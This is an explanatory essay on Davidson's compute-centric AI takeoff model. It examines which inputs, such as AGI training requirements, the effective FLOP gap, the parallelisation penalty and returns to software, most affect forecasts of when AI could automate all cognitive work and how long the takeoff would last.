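# Which inputs matter most in Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

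## What the model calculates and what goes into it

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) is a computer simulation of progress in artificial intelligence. It tracks spending on AI, the quality of chips and algorithms, and the share of human work that AI can take over. From these it estimates when AI could do all the mental work in the world economy, and how long the last stretch before that would take. Tom Davidson designed the model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and published it in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website for them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the site, which has several ready-made analyses, a mathematical description of the model, and a "playground" where anyone can change the inputs and rerun it.

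Davidson started from "Bio Anchors", an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. She used comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed to train an AI able to transform the economy, then projected when a training run would reach that size, mostly by extending past trends. In Davidson's model, research spending drives progress in chips and algorithms, and AI well short of human level already helps develop more capable AI.

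### The question and the two outputs

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. A cognitive task is any work that someone could do remotely or that happens in a human brain, which includes diagnosing a leak as a plumber but not turning the wrench. The percentages weight each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and that organisations could complete the switch within a year if they made it a priority.

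Automating a task requires AI that can do it and enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. Davidson uses "AGI" to mean AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and a single running copy is enough to meet that definition.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting line is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because AI could reach it through one or two lucky successes, such as driving, and 50% too high, because AI might already have transformed the world by then. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that pays for labour, so AI at the starting line could add around $10 trillion a year.

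The model has two main outputs. *Timelines* means the calendar year in which AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks, and *takeoff length* means the number of years it takes to get there from 20%. Some changes to the inputs shorten takeoff but push back the 100% date, so "faster" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which output they mean. Both outputs describe what AI could do, whether or not firms have used it that way. A result of 2044 is compatible with many people still having office jobs that year, since the model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and deploying it.

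### Effective compute

Everything in the model runs through one quantity, the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP per dollar measures the chips' performance relative to their price. Software measures how efficiently the algorithms use each operation. If a 2025 algorithm can do with one FLOP what took a 2020 algorithm ten, the software term has risen tenfold.

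Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two terms at 40% each. Their product therefore grows at a continuous rate of 110% a year, which is a little under half an order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) per year. At that rate, a millionfold increase, or 6 OOMs, takes about 13 years.

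The identity rests on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment. Better algorithms only reduce the compute required. The model has no separate input for training data or for the possibility that AGI needs an entirely new kind of algorithm.

### One step of the simulation

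Each step of the simulation starts with the size of the largest training run, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Davidson's best guesses are that AI can do 20% of tasks with a training run of 1e32 effective FLOP and 100% with one of 1e36 (a one followed by 36 zeros). The code calculates the rest of the curve from these two estimates. AI can do nothing economically significant below 1e30, 5% of tasks at about 4e30, and half at about 5e33. The simulation also checks whether there is enough computing power to run the necessary copies of the AI, though Davidson found that a shortage rarely causes delays.

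Automation then raises output. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, equations that calculate output from labour, capital and effective compute. One is for ordinary goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research.

If AI automates half of all tasks, human workers can move to the other half, which doubles the labour on each remaining task. Total output then doubles if AI also doubles output on the automated half. But there will soon be far more AI workers than there were humans, so output on the automated half can keep rising. How much that raises total output depends on the substitution parameter, ρ, which sets how far abundant output on automated tasks can make up for scarce output on the tasks humans still do. When AI automates a fraction x of tasks, output is multiplied by between 1/(1 − x) and that figure raised to the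 power 1 + 1/(−ρ). With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ, the power is three. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight, and automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and about two.

The same arithmetic applies to research, with "research done per year" in place of GDP. The full model also limits the gains from AI labour, because a fixed share of tasks is done by machines and equipment (in software research, by the computing power used in experiments), and no amount of AI labour can do those tasks. Based on what Davidson calls a "wild guess", unlimited AGIs working with today's capital would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold.

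More research improves software and increases FLOP per dollar. A larger economy provides more money for chips. If GDP growth goes from 3% to 7%, growth in spending on the largest training run also rises by four percentage points. Because software, FLOP per dollar and spending all increase, the next training run is bigger, and the model's next step begins with AI that can do a larger share of tasks.

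Human investment also drives the same loop. The model assumes that the world notices AI's value at "wake-up", the point when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. (A footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of the summary gives 3%, but the main text and the playground use 6%.) Growth in the labour and capital behind hardware research then jumps from about 4% a year to 17%, and growth in software research labour rises from about 20% to 25%. Companies also start to devote a rapidly growing fraction of the world's AI chips to a single training run. On the best-guess curve, wake-up occurs at roughly 5e30 effective FLOP, more than an OOM below the 20% threshold where takeoff begins, so investment is already growing faster by then. Human and AI contributions multiply, so if people double the research effort and automation doubles it again, the total is four times as large.

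### The inputs, and where they come from

The model has several dozen inputs. Each has a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, ordered from slower to faster takeoff. In Epoch AI's public code repository, *Full Takeoff Model*, the aggressive value is the 5th percentile of a distribution, the best guess is the 50th and the conservative value is the 95th. The table below lists the inputs that matter most for understanding the model.

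| Input | Meaning | Best guess | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirements | Compute that would train AGI with 2020 algorithms | 1e36 FLOP | Judgement: the Bio Anchors median of 1e35, plus one OOM because AGI is a higher bar |
| Effective FLOP gap | How many times more effective compute it takes to train AI for 100% of tasks than for 20% | 10,000 | Judgement, with weak hints from AI scaling and brain sizes |
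| Wake-up | Share of tasks automatable when investment speeds up | 6% | Judgement |
| Investment growth after wake-up | Yearly growth of hardware research, software research and global chip spending | 17%, 25%, 22% | Judgement, partly by analogy with wartime industry and past research booms |
| Returns to hardware | Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research | About 5 | Historical data |
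| Returns to software (r) | Doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research | About 1.25 | Historical data, with a shaky estimate of spending |
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | How far automated tasks can make up for human ones | −0.5 | Loosely relevant economic evidence |
| Training–runtime trade-off | How much smaller the training run can be if the AI thinks for longer | 1–3 OOMs | A few experiments, extrapolated a long way |

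The model also includes a parallelisation penalty, λ, which discounts research done in parallel, on the assumption that ten researchers get further in ten years than a hundred do in one. Another input sets how much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy. If AI research is easier to automate, AI will already have sped up its own development considerably by the time it reaches the 20% threshold.

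The data mostly cover rates of progress before 2023. The compute needed to train AGI (1e36 FLOP) and the 10,000-fold gap between that and the compute needed at the start of takeoff are guesses, and Davidson presents them that way. Even the better-measured inputs involve some judgment. In most measurements of particular fields of AI, algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson, following Cotra, assumed a slower 2.5 years for the algorithms that would lead to AGI. He estimates that assuming faster progress would bring AGI two to five years closer.

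### From eight years to five

A toy calculation without automation starts with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). After wake-up, software improves by about 31% a year, while FLOP per dollar and global spending on chips each double roughly every three years. Together, these rates add up to about a third of an OOM per year at first. Hardware progress then speeds up as research accumulates, so Davidson uses 0.4 OOMs per year.

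Growth is faster, at about 0.7 OOMs a year, while companies shift a larger fraction of the world's chips onto the largest training run, until that fraction hits its ceiling. (Davidson describes the fraction as growing about threefold a year, and also as growing at 72%. On his definition of growth rates, 72% is only a doubling, which fits the 0.7 figure.) If the shift supplies one of the four OOMs, ordinary growth of 0.4 OOMs a year has to supply the other three, which takes 7.5 years. Davidson rounds this to eight, an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year.

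If the gap is two orders of magnitude, the shift in chips still covers one of them, which leaves only one for ordinary growth. Takeoff then lasts two or three years, about a third as long as with a gap twice that size.

The FTM models human investment in more detail than the toy model and includes bottlenecks that the toy model ignores. Without AI automation, it lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. Adding automation shortens this to about five years, so AI's help with its own development speeds up takeoff by a factor of roughly 2.5.

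Davidson checks that factor with a simple calculation. Let x be the part of the gap that remains, falling from 1 to 0. Without automation, x falls at a constant speed of 1, so the last stretch of length f takes a time f. With automation, x falls at a speed of 1/x, which increases as the gap shrinks. The last stretch then takes f²/2, and the ratio of the two times is 2/f. With 80% of tasks still to go, f is 0.8 and the ratio is 2.5. The agreement with the simulation may be partly luck, but the calculation shows that most of the acceleration comes near the end.

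### Which best-guess run?

Davidson's best-guess date for full automation is 2044. The same table lists 2050 for Bio Anchors with matching training requirements, but that date is for transformative AI, which is easier to reach than full automation. People who load the best-guess preset in the playground report full automation in about 2040, 20% automation around 2036, and a takeoff closer to three and a half years than five.

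The training–runtime trade-off very probably explains the difference in dates. An AI that generates many answers and picks the best one can match a much larger AI that answers once. OpenAI found that doing this with 100 solutions per maths problem helped as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Spare computing power should be plentiful, since on the best guesses, whoever can train an AGI could also run about ten trillion of them. An AI trained with 100 times too little computing power might therefore still do the work of a billion AGIs, if its owners gave it enough computing power to run 100 billion.

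Davidson introduces this trade-off only after presenting the 2044 figure, and he writes that including it shortens best-guess timelines by about five years. That would move 2044 to 2039, within a year of the playground's result, which includes the trade-off by default. This suggests that the table leaves the trade-off out, though Davidson doesn't say so explicitly. Anyone comparing a modified run with "the" baseline should first check which of the two baselines it is. The Monte Carlo median, taken from thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs, also varies between published versions, from 2043 in Davidson's summary to 2045 in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

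Another, less important mismatch is that Davidson states the training requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI refers to "2022 FLOP" on the website. If 1e36 assumes 2022 algorithms, the requirement is harder to meet, because the figure already includes two years of software progress. At one doubling every 2.5 years, that is a factor of about 1.7, or a quarter of an OOM, which would make the date about half a year later. Explaining 2040 would take a shift in the other direction, and this one is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the 1e36 itself.

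## The published ranking and the two inputs at its top

In 2023 Davidson and Epoch AI tested the inputs one at a time. They ran the model with one input at its conservative value, ran it again with that input at its aggressive value, and kept every other input at its best guess. Epoch AI's code then sorts the inputs by how much takeoff length differs between the two runs. From these results, Davidson concluded that seven inputs matter most for takeoff, in this order:

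1. AGI training requirements
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The parallelisation penalty (λ)
4. Returns to software (r)
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy
6. How much the tasks that humans still do hold back research (the substitution parameter, ρ, as applied to research)
7. The limit on the training–runtime trade-off

This ranking is for takeoff length, and a ranking for timelines could look quite different. An input's rank depends on both how strongly it affects the result and how wide a range Davidson gave it. In the toy calculation without automation, each extra OOM in the gap adds about 2.5 years to takeoff. Varying the gap from 3 to 5 OOMs therefore changes takeoff length by five years, while varying it from 1 to 8 OOMs, the range Davidson considers plausible, changes it by more than 17. So an input can rank high because little is known about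 it, and an input with good data behind it can drop off the list even if it strongly affects the result.

Epoch AI describes the whole exercise as a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

### The trouble with default values

An outside reviewer of the draft made a more specific complaint in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The review is unsigned, but David Schneider-Joseph almost certainly wrote it. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* credits him with suggesting an illustration and some ways to validate the model, and the review contains both.

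Schneider-Joseph objected that testing an input with the others at their default values is misleading if its effect changes when they do. The top two inputs, AGI training requirements and the gap, can interact in this way. If AGI requires a training run of 1e36 FLOP, a gap of 8 OOMs means that AI can do 20% of tasks after a run of 1e28, far larger than any that existed in 2022. If AGI requires 1e31, the same gap puts the 20% threshold at 1e23. Google had already used about 3e24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM, which could not do anywhere near 20% of the world's cognitive work. A gap that wide is impossible if AGI needs only 1e31 FLOP, so for anyone who expects AGI to need so little compute, a test at the best guess of 1e36 exaggerates how much the gap could matter.

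He proposed measuring each input's average effect across all the values the other inputs might take, and doing the same for pairs of inputs to show where two of them interact. He also asked how closely each input and each pair correlates with the results across the Monte Carlo runs. Correlations would be easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because Davidson made large gaps more likely in runs with high training requirements. A correlation between the gap and takeoff length would therefore partly reflect the training requirements.

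The published ranking still holds the other inputs fixed, which is fine for a reader who wants to change only one of Davidson's best guesses. The averaged version would be more useful to someone who doubts several of them.

### Training requirements

The input at the top of the list, AGI training requirements, has had something close to an averaged test. Davidson and Epoch AI ran two Monte Carlo analyses of 10,000 simulations each, using a different distribution for this input in each. The main analysis uses the distribution from Bio Anchors, moved up by one OOM. Davidson also cut the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The resulting median is about 1e36 FLOP. Some people thought this was too high, so he repeated the analysis with a median of about 1e31 FLOP.

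Each of the other inputs falls between its conservative value and its best guess half the time, and between its best guess and its aggressive value the other half. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of the summary, the conservative and aggressive values are hard limits in the published analyses, although Epoch AI's code documentation describes them as 5th and 95th percentiles. Hard limits make extreme results rarer. Davidson thinks he also made the inputs too strongly correlated, which has the opposite effect.

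| Percentile of runs | Full automation, median requirement 1e36 | Full automation, median requirement 1e31 | Takeoff length, 1e36 | Takeoff length, 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

(The takeoff lengths leave out runs that don't reach full automation by 2100.)

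Lowering the median training requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date of full automation forward from 2043 to 2034. It also shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7, a cut of about 40%, and halves the 90th percentile of takeoff length. In calendar years, though, training requirements affect when AGI arrives far more than how long takeoff lasts.

The effect on takeoff is also weaker if one measures takeoff by research tasks. The median time for AI to go from automating 20% of hardware and software research to automating all of it falls only from 4.3 years to 3.7. Takeoff in research is longer to begin with because, in some runs, AI can do most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

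Takeoff is shorter if AGI takes less compute to train, partly because the gap between the 20% threshold and AGI can't be as large. Davidson thought that a training run of about 1e27 effective FLOP, 300 times larger than those of 2022, would still fall short of the 20% threshold. This leaves room for a gap of up to 9 OOMs if AGI needs 1e36 FLOP, but only 4 if it needs 1e31. His best guess for the gap is 2–3 OOMs if AGI needs 1e30 FLOP, and 5–6 if it needs 1e38 or more. Without his judgement about the 1e27 FLOP run, the only limit on the gap is the distance from the largest existing training run to AGI. Davidson's summary gives this distance as 7.5 OOMs when AGI needs 1e36 FLOP, which looks like an arithmetic slip, because the distance from 3e24 to 1e36 is 11.5 OOMs. The full report rounds it to 12.

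The other way involves the share of the world's AI chips that companies devote to the largest training run. In 2023, Davidson estimated that this share could still grow by 3–4 OOMs, but that only 1–2 OOMs of growth would remain by 2030. If AGI is easy to train, takeoff starts early, while the share is still small. Companies can then cross much of the gap by moving existing chips onto one big run, without waiting for better chips or algorithms.

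In the toy calculation, takeoff lasts 7.5 years with a gap of 4 OOMs and one OOM of room to raise the chip share. With two OOMs of room, the faster pace of 0.7 OOMs a year continues for the whole of takeoff, which then lasts 5.7 years. If the gap is also reduced to 2.5 OOMs, takeoff lasts about 3.6 years.

### How wide is the gap?

Training requirements come first in the published list, but the gap is a close second. The review calls the gap "probably the most important input", and Davidson writes in his reading recommendations that it probably is, "perhaps after AGI training requirements". In the aggressive scenario in his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, AI developers cross a gap of 1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts half a year. In the conservative scenario, they cross a gap of 8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts 16 years, 32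 times as long. The gap accounts for a factor of eight of that difference, and all the inputs that affect speed together account for a factor of four.

So a great deal depends on a number for which there is almost no direct evidence. Davidson collected eight considerations and scored each from 1 to 5 according to how much weight he gave it:

| Consideration | What it suggests about the gap | Weight |
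|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirements | Upper limit | 5 |
| Abilities of 2022 AI | The 20% threshold is well above 2022 training runs | 3 |
| Length of the tasks that AI must train on | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences in training compute between fields | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with training compute within one field | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
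| Brain sizes of different animals | Best guess 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain sizes of different people | Best guess 2–3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

His overall best guess is 4 OOMs, though he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8.

The evidence on different fields starts with Lukas Finnveden's projections of how larger versions of OpenAI's GPT language models would do on a set of benchmarks. The models would need 4–5 OOMs more training compute to score 90% on the hardest benchmark than on the easiest. Davidson lowered this gap to 3 OOMs, partly because one of the easiest benchmarks closely resembled the models' training data, and partly because newer training methods get more out of extra compute. He then added 2 OOMs because jobs vary more than language benchmarks do. He also compared GPT-1 with AlphaStar, an AI of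 similar size that plays the video game StarCraft II and took about 10,000 times as much compute to train. If some useful jobs need AI trained the way AlphaStar was, the gap could be wider.

Evidence from within a single field is more mixed. GPT-3 used about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2, and Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that AI would need two more jumps of that size to go from performing 20% of language tasks to performing all of them. In the board game Go, by contrast, 1–3 OOMs would take an AI from intermediate amateur to the best in the world.

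The case for a small gap comes mainly from brains. Studies of brain volume suggest that a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. Multiplying brain size by ten takes 24 steps of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much training data, which makes the training run 100 times larger. That gives a gap of 2 OOMs. (Davidson calls this "extrapolating heroically".)

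The last row of the table is about fitting AI into existing jobs, not about intelligence. Automating part of someone's job often means reorganising the rest of it. Suppose every job consists of 90 small tasks, and automating part of a job isn't worth the trouble until AI can do 80 of them. AI would then go quickly from automating very little to automating whole jobs, even if its abilities grew steadily.

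Schneider-Joseph thought much of this evidence was about the wrong thing. He used the roboticist Hans Moravec's map of human abilities, a landscape in which a rising tide of AI covers the low ground first. Height represents how hard a task is for AI, and area represents how much the task is worth. The gap is a difference in height across the whole map, so progress in one field is little evidence of its size. AI had already passed the best humans in some fields before it had made a start on others. Evidence from Go could make the gap look too wide, because it includes amateurs whom nobody pays to play, and also too narrow, because it leaves out every other job.

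He also objected that Davidson averaged numbers that were only lower bounds. The brain comparisons don't account for AI being much better suited to some tasks than to others, so the true gap should be wider than they indicate. The spread between benchmarks is also a lower bound. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 4, then it is at least 4, and the average of 3 is too low. Some of the lower bounds might also add together. If language tasks span more than 4 OOMs and AlphaStar-style training requires 4 more, the gap could exceed 8.

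He is right about the logic, and the published table still has the problem, because its best guess of 4 is no higher than what Davidson calls a "soft lower bound" from evidence within one field. Davidson acknowledges that several of his estimates are too low. But he also gives a lot of weight to the difficulty of partial automation, which is a reason to go below the other estimates. Schneider-Joseph doubted that a smaller gap was a good way to represent the resulting delays, and wanted the model to include them directly.

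The criticism also has a weakness. Schneider-Joseph measures the gap from the easiest useful task to the hardest, but Davidson's gap begins only once AI can do 20% of tasks. A spread of 4 OOMs between the easiest and hardest benchmarks is therefore not a strict minimum for Davidson's gap. A gap of 5 OOMs seems at least as defensible as 4, and it makes sense to run the model with both.

A wider gap would mean a slower takeoff than Davidson forecast, if the model is otherwise right. Schneider-Joseph suspected that it isn't, and thought there was a good chance that new algorithmic tricks, which the model can't represent, would bring a much faster and earlier takeoff.

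### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

Widening the gap makes takeoff longer. It also makes AGI arrive earlier, as long as AGI training requirements stay the same.

Suppose AGI needs 1e36 FLOP. With a gap of 2 OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e34 FLOP. With a gap of 6 OOMs, it can do them at 1e30, so AI starts to speed up research and economic growth much sooner. Wake-up also comes sooner, and so does the faster growth in investment that follows it. AGI still needs 1e36 FLOP, but developers have AI's help for more of the increase in compute needed to reach it.

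In Davidson's simple, rough check on the effect of automation, automation halves the time it takes to cross the whole gap. Widening the gap by one OOM therefore replaces about 2.5 years of unaided progress before takeoff with 1.25 years of faster progress during takeoff. Takeoff becomes 1.25 years longer, and AGI comes 1.25 years sooner.

The label "aggressive" is therefore misleading for the gap. The aggressive value is small, which shortens takeoff but delays AGI. Someone who sets every input in the playground to "aggressive" to see the earliest possible AGI has set this one the wrong way.

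Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors shows the two inputs changing together:

| AGI training requirements | Effective FLOP gap | Compute for 20% of tasks | Bio Anchors date | FTM date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 1e30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 1e32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 1e33 | 2062 | 2050 |

The middle column follows from the two before it. Between the top and bottom rows, AGI becomes a million times harder to train, but AI that can do 20% of tasks becomes only a thousand times harder. This helps to explain why the FTM date moves by 12 years while the Bio Anchors date moves by 19. The table therefore understates how much training requirements would matter if the gap stayed at 4 OOMs. (The bottom row also contains an error. Davidson gives the difference between the two dates as eight years, but 2050 and 2062 are 12 years apart.)

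Davidson concluded from results like these that the world would probably avoid AGI before 2060 only if training requirements were large *and* the gap was narrow. If AGI is very hard to train but the gap is wide, weaker AI can still arrive early enough to speed up the rest of the work.

All of this assumes that the user knows the training requirements and is unsure about the gap. In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, Davidson instead considers someone who is confident that the gap is wide, perhaps because they expect AI that learns from short tasks to earn trillions of dollars long before AI can learn to do projects that last months. That person should conclude that AGI needs more compute than Bio Anchors suggests, which would probably make both takeoff and the wait for AGI longer.

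### From five years to three

Takeoff lasts about five years in the best-guess run, but the median in the main Monte Carlo analysis is about three. Two features of the Monte Carlo analysis account for the difference.

Some random combinations of inputs are impossible. If a run draws a training requirement of 1e30 FLOP and a gap of 6 OOMs, AI should have been able to do 20% of tasks at 1e24 FLOP, less than Google used to train PaLM. Davidson and Epoch AI therefore rejected any draw implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. They then redrew the other inputs but kept the training requirement, because Bio Anchors had already adjusted its distribution for the fact that AGI didn't seem close.

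As a result, when a low training requirement clashes with a wide gap, the gap has to change. This lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and median takeoff from five years to about four, roughly in proportion (5 × 3.3/4 is 4.1). Someone who trusted the wide gap more than the low training requirement would have rejected the low requirement instead.

The remaining year comes from the fifth input on the list. The Monte Carlo allows for AI research being considerably easier to automate than other work, which brings the median down to about three years. A tenth of the runs have takeoffs of 0.8 years or less. Davidson attributes most takeoffs under a year to a small gap combined with plenty of room to raise the chip share, and to AI having automated a significant part of AI research before takeoff begins.

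## The inputs that set how fast AI speeds up its own development

With every input at its best guess, takeoff lasts 5 years. Davidson and Epoch AI also ran the model with the effects of AI automation switched off, and takeoff then lasted 14. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes the same comparison for five scenarios:

| Scenario | Takeoff with automation | Takeoff without it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
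| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 4.5 times |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years | 2.8 times |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years | 4.1 times |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 2.3 times |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years | 1.7 times |

Davidson's overall figure of about 2.5 is lower than most of these. It fits an average that also covers takeoff in research tasks, where the speed-up is only 1.5 to 3.2 times. (His summary gives 12 years without automation instead of 14. The figure for research tasks is 12.5, so he may have taken it from the wrong column.)

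When takeoff begins, AI has automated 20% of tasks, and growth in research still comes mainly from hiring people. Without bottlenecks, research input is L^(1−f) × C^f, where L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks AI has automated. AI's contribution to the growth of research is therefore f times the growth rate of C. After wake-up, human input to software research grows at 25% a year and effective compute at roughly 100%, so AI overtakes people as the main source of growth when f reaches 25%. The threshold is about the same for hardware research and is 45% for spending on chips. Bottlenecks raise these thresholds, and Davidson suggests 35% as more realistic for software.

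Five of the seven inputs in the published ranking affect how strong AI's contribution becomes, or how early it arrives.

### The parallelisation penalty

The model raises each year's research effort to the power λ before adding it to the running total. Doubling the effort therefore multiplies useful input by 2^λ, which is 1.62 at the playground's default of 0.7 and 1.07 at 0.1. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in the playground, with the other inputs at their best guesses, delays full automation by about five years, from 2040 to 2045. On the aggressive settings, which reach full automation in 2027, the same change delays it by only two years.

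These tests are harder to interpret than they look, because λ and the returns to research, r, come from the same data. If research effort grows at a steady rate, effort raised to the power λ grows λ times as fast, and so eventually does the running total. Each doubling of that total doubles the technology r times, which gives

g(output) = λ × r × g(input)

where g means growth rate. Historical data reveal the two growth rates, and so only the product of λ and r. For graphics chips, FLOP per dollar grew at 28% a year while cumulative research grew at 5.4%, so the product is 5.2. Someone who sets λ to 1 should conclude that r is 5.2, and someone who prefers 0.7 should conclude that it is 7.4. Both then make the same forecast for any steady growth in research. As the *Takeoff speeds report* explains, the higher r exactly offsets the penalty.

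The offset fails when research speeds up. Even with no penalty, faster research takes time to raise the growth rate of a large accumulated total. If growth in hardware research spending rises from 5% to 17% a year, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach 10% annual growth. A lower λ makes this lag longer.

The effect of λ is easiest to see when research effort jumps suddenly. At any moment, technology grows in proportion to this year's effort raised to the power λ, divided by the total so far. If AI multiplied research effort by ten overnight, progress would immediately become five times faster at a λ of 0.7, but only 1.26 times faster at 0.1, and refitting r would not remove this difference. Automation late in takeoff is much more like a jump than like steady growth. λ therefore deserves a high place in the ranking because it determines how quickly progress responds to a sudden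 increase in AI labour, which is a narrower role than its name suggests.

The playground probably compensates for a lower λ, at least in part, by refitting r. If r for software stayed at 1.25, λ × r would drop from 0.875 to 0.125. Before wake-up, with research growing at 20% a year, algorithms would then improve by 2.5% a year instead of 17.5%, and hardware progress would also slow by a factor of seven. With about 11 OOMs between the largest training run of 2022 and AGI, it is hard to see how the delay could then be only five years. Users can check by lowering λ and looking at software growth before wake-up, which should barely change if the playground refits r.

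Anyone who makes the penalty harsher should also raise AGI's productivity by hand, which would offset some of the delay. The penalty applies to many researchers working side by side, but AI can also work faster. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson supposes that AGI could think 1,000 times as fast as a person, and values this at 1,000^(1−λ) compared with adding 1,000 researchers in parallel. That is a factor of ten if λ is two-thirds. He multiplies it by three because AI doesn't need sleep or leisure, and by two for better motivation, which gives an AGI a 60-fold advantage over a human researcher. With a harsher penalty, at a λ of 0.1, the speed is worth about 500 and the total advantage is 3,000.

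### Returns to software

After wake-up, algorithms double in efficiency every 2.2 years if r is 1.25, the best guess, and every 1.1 years if r is 2.5. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the higher value would bring AGI about three years earlier and also shorten takeoff.

Davidson initially got the higher value from the data. OpenAI had found that the computation needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, fell at 52% a year between 2012 and 2020. In Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation, counts of research-paper authors suggested that investment in computer vision grew at about 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives roughly 2.5.

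Davidson then halved this estimate of r, following Cotra. Researchers working on ImageNet could see immediately whether an idea had helped, and nobody has that kind of feedback on training an AGI. Researchers may also tend to measure progress in the fields where it is fastest. On the other hand, some new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, and for those ImageNet understates progress towards AGI. The estimate of investment is no more certain. Besiroglu put the growth rate for language research at 36%, and if investment in vision had grown that fast, r would be about 1.4 without any halving. Davidson's range for r in the Monte Carlo analysis, 0.8 to 5, seems about right given how limited the evidence is.

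The range for r includes 1, the threshold above which progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. Davidson calls this a software-only singularity. Suppose 1,000 AGIs on a fixed stock of chips take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. If r is above 1, algorithms become more than twice as efficient, so the same chips can run more than 2,000 AGIs. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work, but the workforce has more than doubled, so it takes less than a year. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless the supply of chips grows. With a parallelisation penalty, λ × r must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating, so a user who lowers λ without refitting r can cross the threshold by accident.

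The relevant r is the one at the time of AGI, when many of the easier improvements will be gone. Davidson started from another estimate based on ImageNet, this time for the computation needed to run a model, which gave an r of 2.9. He reduced it to 2.2 because research on ImageNet had probably grown faster than computer vision as a whole, and then to 1.7 because researchers before 2012 had little reason to save computation, so some of the gains were a one-off. Finally, he cut it by another third to account for approaching physical limits, which left 1.1.

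Two other sources gave similar results. *Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Thompson and colleagues (2022), implied an r of 4 for image models, or 1.5 after the same adjustments. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, by Sherry and Thompson, which covers many kinds of algorithms, implied 2.5, or 1.6 after the last adjustment. That result drops to 0.9 if the algorithms process a million items instead of a billion, and Davidson knew of no principled way to choose between the two sizes.

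All these estimates cover only ways to do what AI can already do using less compute. Davidson thought new abilities would matter more, and including them raised his estimate of the chance of a software-only singularity from about 50% to 85%. He then lowered it to 65% to account for possible bottlenecks.

The best-guess setting is more conservative than that. If r falls by a third from 1.25 before AGI, it reaches 0.83, which is below the threshold. Someone who shares Davidson's view that a software-only singularity is more likely than not should try a higher r than his default.

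### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Automation raises research output by the same formula as GDP. If AI automates a share x of tasks, the boost is at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI labour on those tasks, the substitution parameter, ρ, limits it to

(1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

| Share of research tasks automated | Smallest boost | Largest boost, ρ = −1.25 | Largest boost, ρ = −0.5 | Largest boost, ρ = −0.2 |
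|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 | 8 | 64 |
| 75% | 4 | 12 | 64 | about 4,100 |
| 90% | 10 | 63 | 1,000 | 1 million |

A pessimistic assumption about bottlenecks gives nearly the same boost as the best guess of −0.5 at the start of takeoff, but the two estimates differ by a factor of 16 by the time AI has automated 90% of tasks. Most of the takeoff period has passed by then, which may be why this input ranks only sixth in importance for takeoff length.

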